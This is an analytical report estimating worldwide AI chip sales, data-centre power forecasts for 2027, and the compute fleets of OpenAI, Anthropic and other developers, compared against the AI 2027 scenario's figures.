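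Huawei's numbers come from outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 Ascend 910C chips and 152,000 of the older 910B, while Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, perhaps because it excluded chips with imported parts. Epoch AI settled on 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs, together worth about 530,000 H100e.

The database also covers AMD and the Chinese company Cambricon. Epoch AI has to separate AMD's AI chip revenue from its sales of ordinary server processors. For Cambricon, Epoch AI derives a count of about 110,000 AI chips in 2025 from the company's published sales figure, but these amount to less than 30,000 H100e. The database leaves out chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks the omitted makers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing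 power.

### The size of the errors

Most of the database's 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate, according to Epoch AI, but they vary by maker. These are examples from the January 2026 version, for the third quarter of 2025:

| Chip | Main evidence | Chips sold | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's revenue | 541,000 | 461,000–638,000 |
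| Google TPU v6e | Broadcom's revenue | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | Broadcom's revenue | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 |
| AMD MI350X | AMD's revenue | 36,000 | 27,000–47,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Analysts' estimates | 150,000 | 125,000–175,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Data-centre sites | 575,000 | none given |

Huawei's interval is misleadingly narrow, and Epoch AI warns readers not to take it too literally because it has no revenue model for the company. Amazon's figure was the least reliable. Epoch AI noted beside it that it was relatively confident Amazon had shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025. The revised model implies about 325,000 for the quarter instead of 575,000.

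These errors matter less for the world total, because Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the computing power and has one of the narrower intervals. Errors for different makers can also cancel out. The January revision added about 0.8 million H100e of TPUs, and the later correction for Amazon removed about 0.7 million.

### The totals for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a total of more than 15 million H100e in the database's first release, on 8 January 2026. Three weeks later, the database's rows added up to about 18 million, although they covered only part of the last quarter of 2025. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave a total of about 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

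Not all of those chips were running. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, those in operation at the end of December were the ones sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If the lag is two quarters, the figure is 12 million. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took only weeks. But Nvidia can record a sale when it delivers GPUs to a server manufacturer, well before a data centre receives them.

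Epoch AI's later *Data Insights* give growth rates and one maker's shipments but no new world total. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The totals above imply sales of about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. At the 2.5-fold rate, makers would have sold another 19 million in the first nine months of 2026, for a cumulative total of about 39 million by the end of September.

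Broadcom's shipments fit that rate. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the company shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter and twice the computing power. The database's January figures show that Broadcom shipped nearly as many TPUs, 781,000, in the third quarter of 2025, but they equaled only 0.8 million H100e. Almost all of the 2.5-fold growth in computing power over the year therefore came from better chips. A v6e equals 0.93 H100e and a v7 equals 2.3. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom had also begun production shipments of a newer model, the TPU 8i.

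Nvidia's revenue allows a rough check on the rest. If computing made up 82% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026, and its chips cost as much per H100e as the B300, about $17,000, Nvidia sold 5.2 million H100e. Adding Google's 2 million gives 7.2 million. The two companies supplied about 85% of the market a year earlier, so if their share was unchanged, all makers together sold roughly 8.5 million, about 2.3 times the 3.7 million sold in the third quarter of 2025. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips should provide more arithmetic per dollar than the B300.

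### Horinger and China's share

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest by AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power. That capacity is 0.5% of the 16 million H100e operating worldwide at the end of 2025. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

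Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200s, so China's plentiful electricity only partly makes up for weaker chips. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, an increase of about 75% in a little over a year. The world's stock is growing faster, so Horinger's share of it would shrink.

The site has more information about Huawei's chips than about all the computing power available to Chinese companies. Nvidia sold about 15 times as many H100e as Huawei in the first three quarters of 2025, according to the database's January figures. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia. But China also imports chips. About 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone there, compared with 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart,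 Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

China's H100e total also understates how much text its chips can generate, because the database's January version counts about 1.5 million H20s as only 0.22 million H100e.

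### Two growth rates from one database

Before publishing the 2.5-fold rate, Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI fitted both rates to quarterly sales, although its description of the earlier one suggests growth in the total stock. The earlier rate is higher mainly because its fit starts in 2022 and includes 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT.

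A gap in the data may also have raised the 3.3-fold rate. The database starts in 2022 for Nvidia and Google but only in 2024 for the other makers, so their chips appear all at once. Epoch AI says this should have little effect because the other makers accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024. But in the January figures, their share of computing power in that quarter is 25%.

The choice of rate has a large effect by 2027. Multiplying the operating stock by 3.3 for two years gives:

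16 million × 3.3 × 3.3 = 174 million H100e at the end of 2027

The 2.5-fold rate applies to yearly additions. About 11 million H100e came into operation during 2025, so the additions would be 27 million in 2026 and 67 million in 2027:

16 million + 27 million + 67 million = 110 million H100e at the end of 2027

Nearly all of the difference comes from the growth rate rather than from whether it is applied to the stock or to the additions. Applying 3.3 to the additions would give about 167 million, and applying 2.5 to the stock would give 100 million. The 90% interval for the 3.3-fold rate gives an even wider range, from 117 million to 269 million.

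The projection of 174 million H100e is hard to believe because of the spending it would require. Companies would have to install about 121 million H100e in 2027 alone, which would cost $1.8 trillion at the $15,000 each that Dean expects for servers and networking that year. The 67 million H100e in the lower projection would cost $1 trillion, about what Epoch AI suggests the industry might invest in 2027.

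Growth could also fall below 2.5-fold. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which together would give 2.2-fold growth. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not appeared in the company's sales by July 2026. If yearly additions only doubled, the stock at the end of 2027 would be about 80 million H100-equivalents. None of these projections accounts for limits on electricity or chip production.

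### Deployment lag and retirement

The 110 million figure starts from a whole year of additions. Starting instead from the latest quarter in the totals, the 4 million H100e sold at the end of 2025, and applying the 2.5-fold rate quarter by quarter gives a lower result:

| End of year | Sold | Operating, one-quarter lag | Operating, two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20M | 16M | 12M |
| 2026 | 49M | 39M | 31M |
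| 2027 | 123M | 98M | 78M |

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives a similar growth rate for computing capacity, 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 would grow to 108 million by the end of 2027.

The lag matters more as sales grow. A one-quarter delay kept about 4 million H100e out of operation at the end of 2025, and the same delay would keep 25 million out of operation at the end of 2027. If most operators could install chips in a month, about 114 million would be running then.

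The quarterly calculation starts from sales of 4 million, which is imprecise because it is the difference between two rounded totals. If sales in that quarter were 5 million, the operating stock at the end of 2027 would be about 19 million higher.

The count still includes retired chips, but this has a much smaller effect because older chips make up so little of a fast-growing stock. If chips last four years, as Dean assumes, those sold in 2022 and 2023 will have been retired by the end of 2027. They total only 1.6 million H100e in the January figures, though these leave out some makers. If chips last three years, everything sold by the end of 2024 will have been retired, or about 7 million H100e.

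### How the count compares with AI 2027

Dean's stock adds up chips as factories produce them, so the number sold is the closest match. But a company can only run models on chips that are in operation, so both belong in the comparison:

| End of year | *AI 2027* | Sold, from the count | Operating, one-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4M | 1.6M | 1M |
| 2024 | 8.5M | 7M | 5M |
| 2025 | 18M | 20M | 16M |
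| 2026 | 40M | 49M (projected) | 39–43M (projected) |
| 2027 | 100M | 123M (projected) | 98–110M (projected) |

For 2025, Dean's forecast falls between the number sold and the number operating. This agreement is partly luck. Dean started with more than twice as many H100e as the database has for 2023, but sales then grew faster than Dean expected, so the two errors offset each other. Much of the difference in the starting totals comes from earlier years, for which Dean assumed 2 million H100e, while the database has about 0.3 million for 2022 and nothing before that. The two estimates of Nvidia's sales in 2023 itself are close, at 1.2 million H100e in Dean's forecast and 1.1 million in the database.

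The projected operating stock at the end of 2027 is within about 10% of Dean's forecast of 100 million, so the forecast remains a reasonable central estimate. The projection still depends on another year of 2.5-fold growth, and a lag of two quarters would leave the operating stock about a fifth below the forecast.

A forecast on the prediction site Metaculus is much lower, at about 65 million H100e for January 2028, but few forecasters contributed. To reach 65 million from the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025, yearly additions would have to grow only about 1.7-fold a year. Of the cases based on the 2.5-fold rate, only the one with a two-quarter lag and a three-year chip life comes close, at about 71 million.

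## SemiAnalysis's forecast of data-centre power in 2027

Chips need buildings that supply power and cooling, so analysts can also project 2027 capacity from data-centre construction. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecast in October that companies would add about 50 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity worldwide in 2027, roughly as much as all the capacity built up to 2024.

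SemiAnalysis builds its forecasts site by site. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 6,000 data centres, which its analysts follow through property records, permits and satellite images. The analysts judge how far construction has got by looking for cleared ground, a steel frame or cooling units on a roof, and they estimate their own completion date for each site, which can differ from the owner's.

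In October, 60 GW was under construction. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list 40 campuses due to open in 2027, with a total capacity of more than 24 GW. Most are over halfway done and already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. The largest American cloud companies are starting more construction each quarter than ever before. Customers had signed almost $1 trillion of non-cancellable leases in 2026.

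### What the 50 GW includes

SemiAnalysis's model measures "critical IT power", so the 50 GW most likely excludes cooling and other building loads. It probably isn't all for AI, because the model covers large cloud sites and rented data centres in general, although it focuses on demand from AI chips. The comparison with 2024 also suggests that the figure includes all data centres, since Dean put AI data centres at only 9 GW at the end of that year.

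A second figure, 43 GW, comes from a podcast on which the investor Brad Gerstner showed SemiAnalysis's data and called its forecast too aggressive. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues repeated the number without correcting or explaining it, but they described Gerstner's own estimate of 25 GW as close to half of theirs, which fits a forecast of 50 GW better than one of 43 GW. The 43 GW figure may come from an earlier version of the forecast or leave out some sites.

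Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* also cites a SemiAnalysis figure of 38 GW for 2027, which is probably the American part of the total. 李's *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析* reports that SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, speaking at a conference on 23 October, put construction in 2027 at nearly 50 GW worldwide and about 35 GW in the United States.

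### Delays, grid connections and money

Gerstner called the 25 GW estimate a hunch. The 40 campuses alone would almost reach that total, so the estimate could be right only if many of them were delayed until 2028 or if little opened at the several hundred other sites where construction is well advanced. But SemiAnalysis's forecast allows for little delay. To add 50 GW by the end of 2027, builders would have to finish five-sixths of the 60 GW under construction, unless they also start and complete other projects in that time.

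A similar dispute had already taken place over 2026. The research firm Sightline Climate expected about 12 GW to open in the United States that year but found only 5 GW under construction, and news outlets concluded that half of the capacity would be late or cancelled. Patrizio (2026) repeated the claim as late as July, in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, answered that two cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, and that most of the supposedly late projects were announcements with no equipment on order. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its own forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for rented ones. A stable forecast can still be wrong,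 but SemiAnalysis had looked at the individual sites.

Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe projects that fell behind. The developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 100 megawatts in New Jersey by the end of 2025, but only about 25 were running by then. Suppliers delivered equipment late, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took much longer than building the shell. The first 50 megawatts took 10 or 11 months instead of the planned four, which was still fast for the industry.

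An Oracle campus in New Mexico is further behind because of its power supply. Oracle planned to generate electricity on site with gas turbines, but their emissions came close to a legal threshold and the state postponed its decision. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but need the same new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. In June 2026 Oracle was still telling investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expected 2029.

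Companies generate their own electricity because grid connections are slow, and speculative requests make it hard to tell how much of the connection queue is real demand. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of this "phantom" demand from projects that are unlikely to go ahead. Buyers of on-site generating equipment also face a queue. An anonymous analyst known as Mr. P says in *“网红芯片分析师”P Equity访谈*, an interview published by 叶, that a gas turbine ordered today might not arrive until 2030.

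Labour is harder to quantify. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that some workers do not turn up, and Vincent (2026), in the industry research round-up *Reports*, lists the workforce among the constraints on construction. More than 300 places in the United States have adopted local bans, but SemiAnalysis expects delays to only 2.3 of the 21 GW planned there, not counting a separate pause in Texas.

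A lack of money could hold back more capacity than any of these. Patel says a gigawatt now costs over $60 billion to build and equip, up from about $40 billion in 2024, so 50 GW would cost $3 trillion. Mr. P expects the largest cloud companies to invest $1.1–1.2 trillion in 2027, and Patel estimates that other builders take on nearly half of all construction. If both are right, total spending would be about $2.2 trillion, enough for 37 GW. This estimate is rough, partly because companies start paying for a building a year or more before it opens.

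Builders outside the largest cloud companies have to borrow at high rates. Patel said that even a company building for Anthropic was paying about 15%, and that builders without a comparable long-term customer could hardly borrow. According to *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), SpaceX alone aims to add 6–8 GW in 2027, and perhaps more than 10, at a cost of $300–500 billion. That would be 12–20% of the 50 GW, and SpaceX is far less profitable than the cloud companies whose spending it would match.

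In November, less than four weeks after publishing the 50 GW forecast, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecasts for AI chips. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that it cited slower revenue growth at the leading AI companies, more cautious lenders, and delays to 5.8 GW of American capacity after the midterm elections. Builders had planned to open that capacity between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Even if all of it had been due in 2027, the delays would lower that year's forecast only to about 44 GW. About 40 GW therefore looks more likely than 50 or 25.

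### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 server draws 1,833 watts per GPU, and adds 14% for networking and other computing equipment. This gives 2,090 watts of IT power for a GPU that counts as 2.53 H100e:

1 GW ÷ 2,090 watts = 478,000 GPUs

478,000 × 2.53 = 1.2 million H100e

At this rate, 50 GW would power about 60 million H100e and 25 GW about 30 million. The 14% is uncertain. Epoch AI's range is zero to 35%, so 50 GW could power between 51 and 69 million.

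If the 50 GW covers whole buildings, and total power is 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power, 29 to 45 GW is left for computing equipment. The capacity used for ordinary cloud computing, storage and websites must also be subtracted to find the power available for AI.

The chip generation matters more than either correction. Nvidia's site design fits 400,000 Rubin GPUs into a gigawatt. At 8.8 H100e each, they provide 3.5 million H100e, almost three times as many as a gigawatt of GB200s. Nvidia's gigawatt includes cooling, so a gigawatt of IT power would provide slightly more.

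| H100e added in 2027 | 50 GW | 43 GW | 25 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IT power, all GB200 | 60M | 52M | 30M |
| Building power, 1.1 times IT power | 55M | 47M | 28M |
| Building power, 1.7 times IT power | 36M | 31M | 18M |
| IT power, 30% of it not for AI | 42M | 36M | 21M |
| All Rubin, by 8-bit rate | 176M | 151M | 88M |
| All Rubin, by 16-bit rate | 80M | 69M | 40M |
| Half GB200, half Rubin, 30% not for AI | 83M | 71M | 41M |

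The 30% for other computing and the even split between GB200s and Rubins in the last row are assumptions. Including Google's and Amazon's chips would lower the result. Epoch AI's figures give about 1 million H100e per gigawatt for the TPUs in Google's fleet and 750,000 for Trainium2, although both companies are now installing newer models.

The last row is the most realistic of these cases. Its range of 41 to 83 million H100e includes both the 67 million that Epoch AI's sales count suggests for 2027 and the 60 million that Dean forecast. Dean expected those 60 million to need only 33 GW, or 550 watts per H100e, which is between the figures for GB200s (about 830 watts) and Rubins (about 280 watts).

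The 176 million H100-equivalents in the table can't be reached, because there won't be enough chips. Filling 50 GW would take 20 million Rubins, but if all the chip production in Dean's forecast for 2027 went to Rubins, it would make about 12.5 million.

### Memory and logic as the next limit

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that memory and processors could replace power and buildings as the main constraint in 2027–28. Patel argues that builders can work around a weak grid with turbines, engines and fuel cells, while a new chip or memory factory takes years to build.

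The supply chain was already tight in 2026. Patel named substrates, the layered boards on which chip packages sit, as one of the most serious shortages, because their Japanese suppliers have been cautious about expanding. Mr. P expects that shortage to last until at least 2028. An expert from the chipmaker AMD told Mr. P that there were enough bare processors, and that the bottlenecks were power, advanced packaging and memory. But Nvidia and Broadcom listed wafers, as well as memory and substrates, among the limits on their output.

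Memory is in short supply partly because HBM uses so much factory space. The Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, who spoke alongside Patel in October, said that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DDR5 memory of the same capacity. Each gigabyte made for an AI chip therefore displaces several gigabytes for other computers. In July, Patel said that memory prices had risen fourfold and could double or triple again, according to 张, in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*. Rasgon expects chip and memory makers to start using new clean rooms in 2027, but he expects most of the added output to come in 2028 and 2029.

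However, Mr. P recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggesting that the company had enough chips but too few powered racks to put them in, although Google and Amazon reported a shortage of computing capacity. In August, Elon Musk wrote that a lack of transformers, wiring and cooling equipment would prevent about 15 GW of the AI chips made in 2027 from being switched on that year (24/7 Wall St., *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle*, 2026). He called this a consensus estimate but did not name a source. At the GB200 rate, those chips would amount to 18 million H100e.

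SemiAnalysis's November revision lowers expected demand, which makes a severe memory shortage less likely. 456X Semi-AI reports that SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2027 by 19%, to $627 billion. SemiAnalysis also cut the expected power draw of Nvidia's chips that year by 14%, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026), and it now expects HBM prices to fall. Under this forecast, there could still be too few chips to fill the available data centres, but because of a lack of money rather than memory.

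Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 costs $37,000. At that price, $627 billion would buy 17 million GPUs, which would draw 35 GW and amount to 43 million H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis's earlier spending forecast, about $774 billion, would have bought enough GPUs to draw 44 GW.

If data centres had 50 GW ready for AI but chips arrived to use only 35 GW, an estimate based on power would be 60 million H100e when only 43 million were running, about 40% too high. More buildings would not increase the number of models the world could run, so counting chips would give a better forecast. Chips would also enter use sooner after being sold, so the operating stock would follow sales more closely.

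Operators with spare power would also keep old chips running. An operator short of power can replace H100s with GB200s and get about 75% more H100e from the same gigawatt. If chips are scarce instead, the operator gains more by keeping both, so the average gigawatt powers fewer H100e. Mr. P said that some chips four or five years old already rented for more than they used to.

The estimate of 43 million H100e is probably too low, because it assumes GB200 prices for every chip. A GB200 costs about $14,600 per H100e, while Google's TPU v7 costs only about $5,200. Buyers would have to pay an average of $9,400 per H100e for $627 billion to cover the 67 million H100e implied by the sales trend. Rubin would cost no more than that per H100e at any price up to about $82,000 per GPU.

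## The fleets of OpenAI and Anthropic

In *AI 2027*, hundreds of thousands of AI researchers run on one company's chips, so the scenario depends on the size of that company's fleet as well as on the world total. AI companies don't publish chip counts, so Epoch AI estimates their fleets mainly from public figures for the power of the data centres they use and their spending on renting them.

### OpenAI's fleet from its power

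OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 GW of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. No other leading developer has published such a series, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

To convert power into H100e, Epoch AI has to work out which chips OpenAI was using. Until 2025 OpenAI rented almost only Nvidia chips, mostly on contracts of several years, so a chip that joined the fleet stayed in it. Epoch AI therefore assumes that each year's new power went to the chips Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing for the lag between sale and installation. It divides the power among chip models in proportion to the total power drawn by the units sold. If Nvidia sold a million H100s at 1,500 watts each and a million A100s, the previous generation, at 1,000 watts each, H100s would get 60% of the new power.

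By the end of 2025, this method gives OpenAI about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell. A Hopper chip needs 1,453 watts of IT power and a Blackwell 2,090, so the two generations use about equal shares of the electricity:

1.48 × 1,453 W + 1 × 2,090 W = 4,240 W

1.48 × 1 + 1 × 2.53 = 4.01 H100e

4.01 H100e ÷ 4,240 W = about 945 H100e per megawatt

At that rate, 1,900 megawatts would power 1.8 million H100e. The full model also includes A100s, which do less arithmetic per watt, and makes small corrections to the power figure. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

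| End of year | Disclosed power | H100e | H100e per megawatt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 500 (whole fleet) |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | about 700 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | about 1,040 |

OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold in two years while its H100e grew 17-fold, because each new generation of chips does more with the same electricity.

Several inputs could move the 2025 estimate by 15% or more. On its own, Epoch AI's range for the power of networking and other equipment would put the fleet between 1.47 and 1.98 million. The installation lag matters about as much, because a long lag would mean that more of the chips OpenAI switched on in 2025 were Hopper rather than Blackwell.

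The largest possible error would come from misreading what OpenAI's power figures include. If the 1.9 GW includes cooling and other building loads, the fleet could be as small as about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI gives this reading only a 10% chance, because technology companies usually quote the power of their IT equipment alone and 1 million H100e would be surprisingly little compute for what OpenAI spends.

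### The check from spending

The second method divides what a company pays by the rental price:

H100e = spending per year ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A yearly total reflects the average fleet over the year, so Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's annual rate of spending at the end of 2025, which was about $24 billion if spending grew smoothly. From this, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet was 1.64 million H100e, which corresponds to about $1.70 per H100e-hour. SemiAnalysis's surveys from August 2025 imply $1.30 to $1.60 on three-year contracts, so Epoch AI's price is reasonable, if a little high.

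The two methods differ by only 6% for the end of 2025, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The spending method's interval is wide, from 1.14 to 2.41 million H100e. The methods are also not fully independent, because Epoch AI cites the spending estimate as one reason for reading OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power. They disagree more for the end of 2024, with 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Dean's estimate for that date, also based on spending, falls between them at 460,000. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly.

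### Anthropic's mixed fleet

Anthropic had not published its power capacity when Epoch AI made its estimate. The main input, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, comes from a memo to investors in which OpenAI compared itself with Anthropic. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, and it was estimating another company's capacity, so Epoch AI uses a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025.

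Nvidia's sales mix can't convert Anthropic's power, because Anthropic also rents Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The TPUs in Google's fleet provide about 1,009 H100e per megawatt, close enough to the 945 of OpenAI's Nvidia mix that Epoch AI combines the two at 977. Trainium2 provides only 754. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 used about 52% of Anthropic's power, which gives a blended rate of 865:

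1,377 megawatts × 865 H100e per megawatt = 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval is 0.84 to 1.72 million, and most of its width comes from the memo. The chip mix matters less, since raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 to 1.11 million.

Anthropic's spending suggests a fleet smaller than 1.19 million H100e. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although it had 74% of OpenAI's power according to the memo. If its spending grew smoothly, Anthropic was spending about $11 billion a year by the end of December. For 1.19 million H100e, that works out to $1.05 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.60 for OpenAI's 1.74 million. At OpenAI's price, Anthropic could have rented only about 780,000 H100e, which is below Epoch AI's interval.

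But a lower price is plausible. SemiAnalysis estimates that running Google's TPU v7 costs 44% less per hour than running a GB200 with similar arithmetic speed, and Trainium chips are cheap too. The data centres also support the larger estimate. At the end of 2025, an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic under Project Rainier, had about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips. A site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also used had another 200,000. If Anthropic's whole fleet were 780,000 H100e, these two sites would leave only about 110,000 for the large numbers of TPUs and Nvidia chips it rents elsewhere.

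Epoch AI had no power figure for the end of 2024, so it estimated Anthropic's fleet from spending alone. Spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year, at $1.95 an hour per H100e, gives 209,000 H100e. By that estimate, Anthropic's fleet would have grown 5.7-fold in 2025, compared with 4.5-fold for OpenAI, but some of the difference may come from the change of method.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

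Epoch AI also estimates the fleets of three developers that belong to larger companies:

| Developer | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M | 1.01M–2.55M |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M | 0.61M–1.64M |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62M | 0.55M–0.70M |

The amount of compute Google and Meta devote to their AI models is uncertain because they also use their chips for other work. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall. Given this uncertainty, DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI or considerably less. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e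 running and used perhaps half of them to recommend posts and advertisements.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has stated how many chips its two Colossus sites near Memphis contain. The median on Epoch AI's methodology page is slightly higher, at 635,000, because part of an extension may already have been running.

### How much of a fleet serves customers

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving its products and research, including training. Research had the larger share in 2024. Anthropic used most of its compute for research in 2025 and continued to do so into 2026. Its IPO prospectus shows that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Dean's division for 2026 allocates 28% of compute to serving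 customers, which is close to Anthropic's share but well below OpenAI's in 2025.

These accounts separate customers from research, which is different from separating inference from training. When a company's researchers use AI agents to write code, or its models generate training data, the chips are doing inference even though the cost counts as research. OpenAI's half for customers is therefore a lower bound on its inference. Epoch AI found that the value of coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers, at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development.

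Models that run on other companies' chips complicate the count further. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and runs them on its own hardware. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the chips. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it has received none of the revenue. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total. Including them might add about 25%, or 435,000 H100e, although OpenAI could not move them to research.

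Anthropic has a different arrangement with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It pays for the compute used to serve its models through their platforms, records all of the revenue and gives the cloud companies a share, so Epoch AI counts the chips as Anthropic's. These chips were about 10% of Anthropic's fleet in 2025. Epoch AI derives this figure from the $360 million that Anthropic paid the cloud companies that year, which suggests sales of roughly $1 billion through their platforms, or 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue. The chips' share of the whole fleet was about half that percentage because research took most of the fleet.

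By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic's fleet was 68% as large as OpenAI's. Adding Microsoft's chips to OpenAI's total lowers that to 55%. The count without Microsoft's chips is better for forecasting how many AI researchers a company could run, because it includes only chips the company can reassign.

### The fleets at the end of 2026

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If spending grows smoothly, it will reach about $83 billion a year by the end of December. At $1.60 per H100e-hour, the price implied by OpenAI's power and spending a year earlier, that would pay for 5.9 million H100e. Rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and if that increase applied to OpenAI's whole fleet, the same spending would pay for only 4.6 million. But 5.9 million is the better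 estimate, because long contracts protect OpenAI from most of the increase and newer chips usually cost less per unit of computation.

Estimating from power capacity gives a similar result. In spring 2026, some outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of the year. OpenAI would have to add 3.1 to 4.1 GW to reach that. If the new capacity consists of GB200s, at 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt, OpenAI's whole fleet would be 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e.

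Anthropic disclosed actual spending figures when it updated its prospectus in November. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

Anthropic pays more for some of its compute than for the rest, so dividing its whole bill by one price would misestimate its fleet. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that $5 billion of the quarter's compute was under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic does not name the supplier, but it began renting SpaceX's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 in May, and SpaceX's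 largest customer also paid about $5 billion in the third quarter. Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

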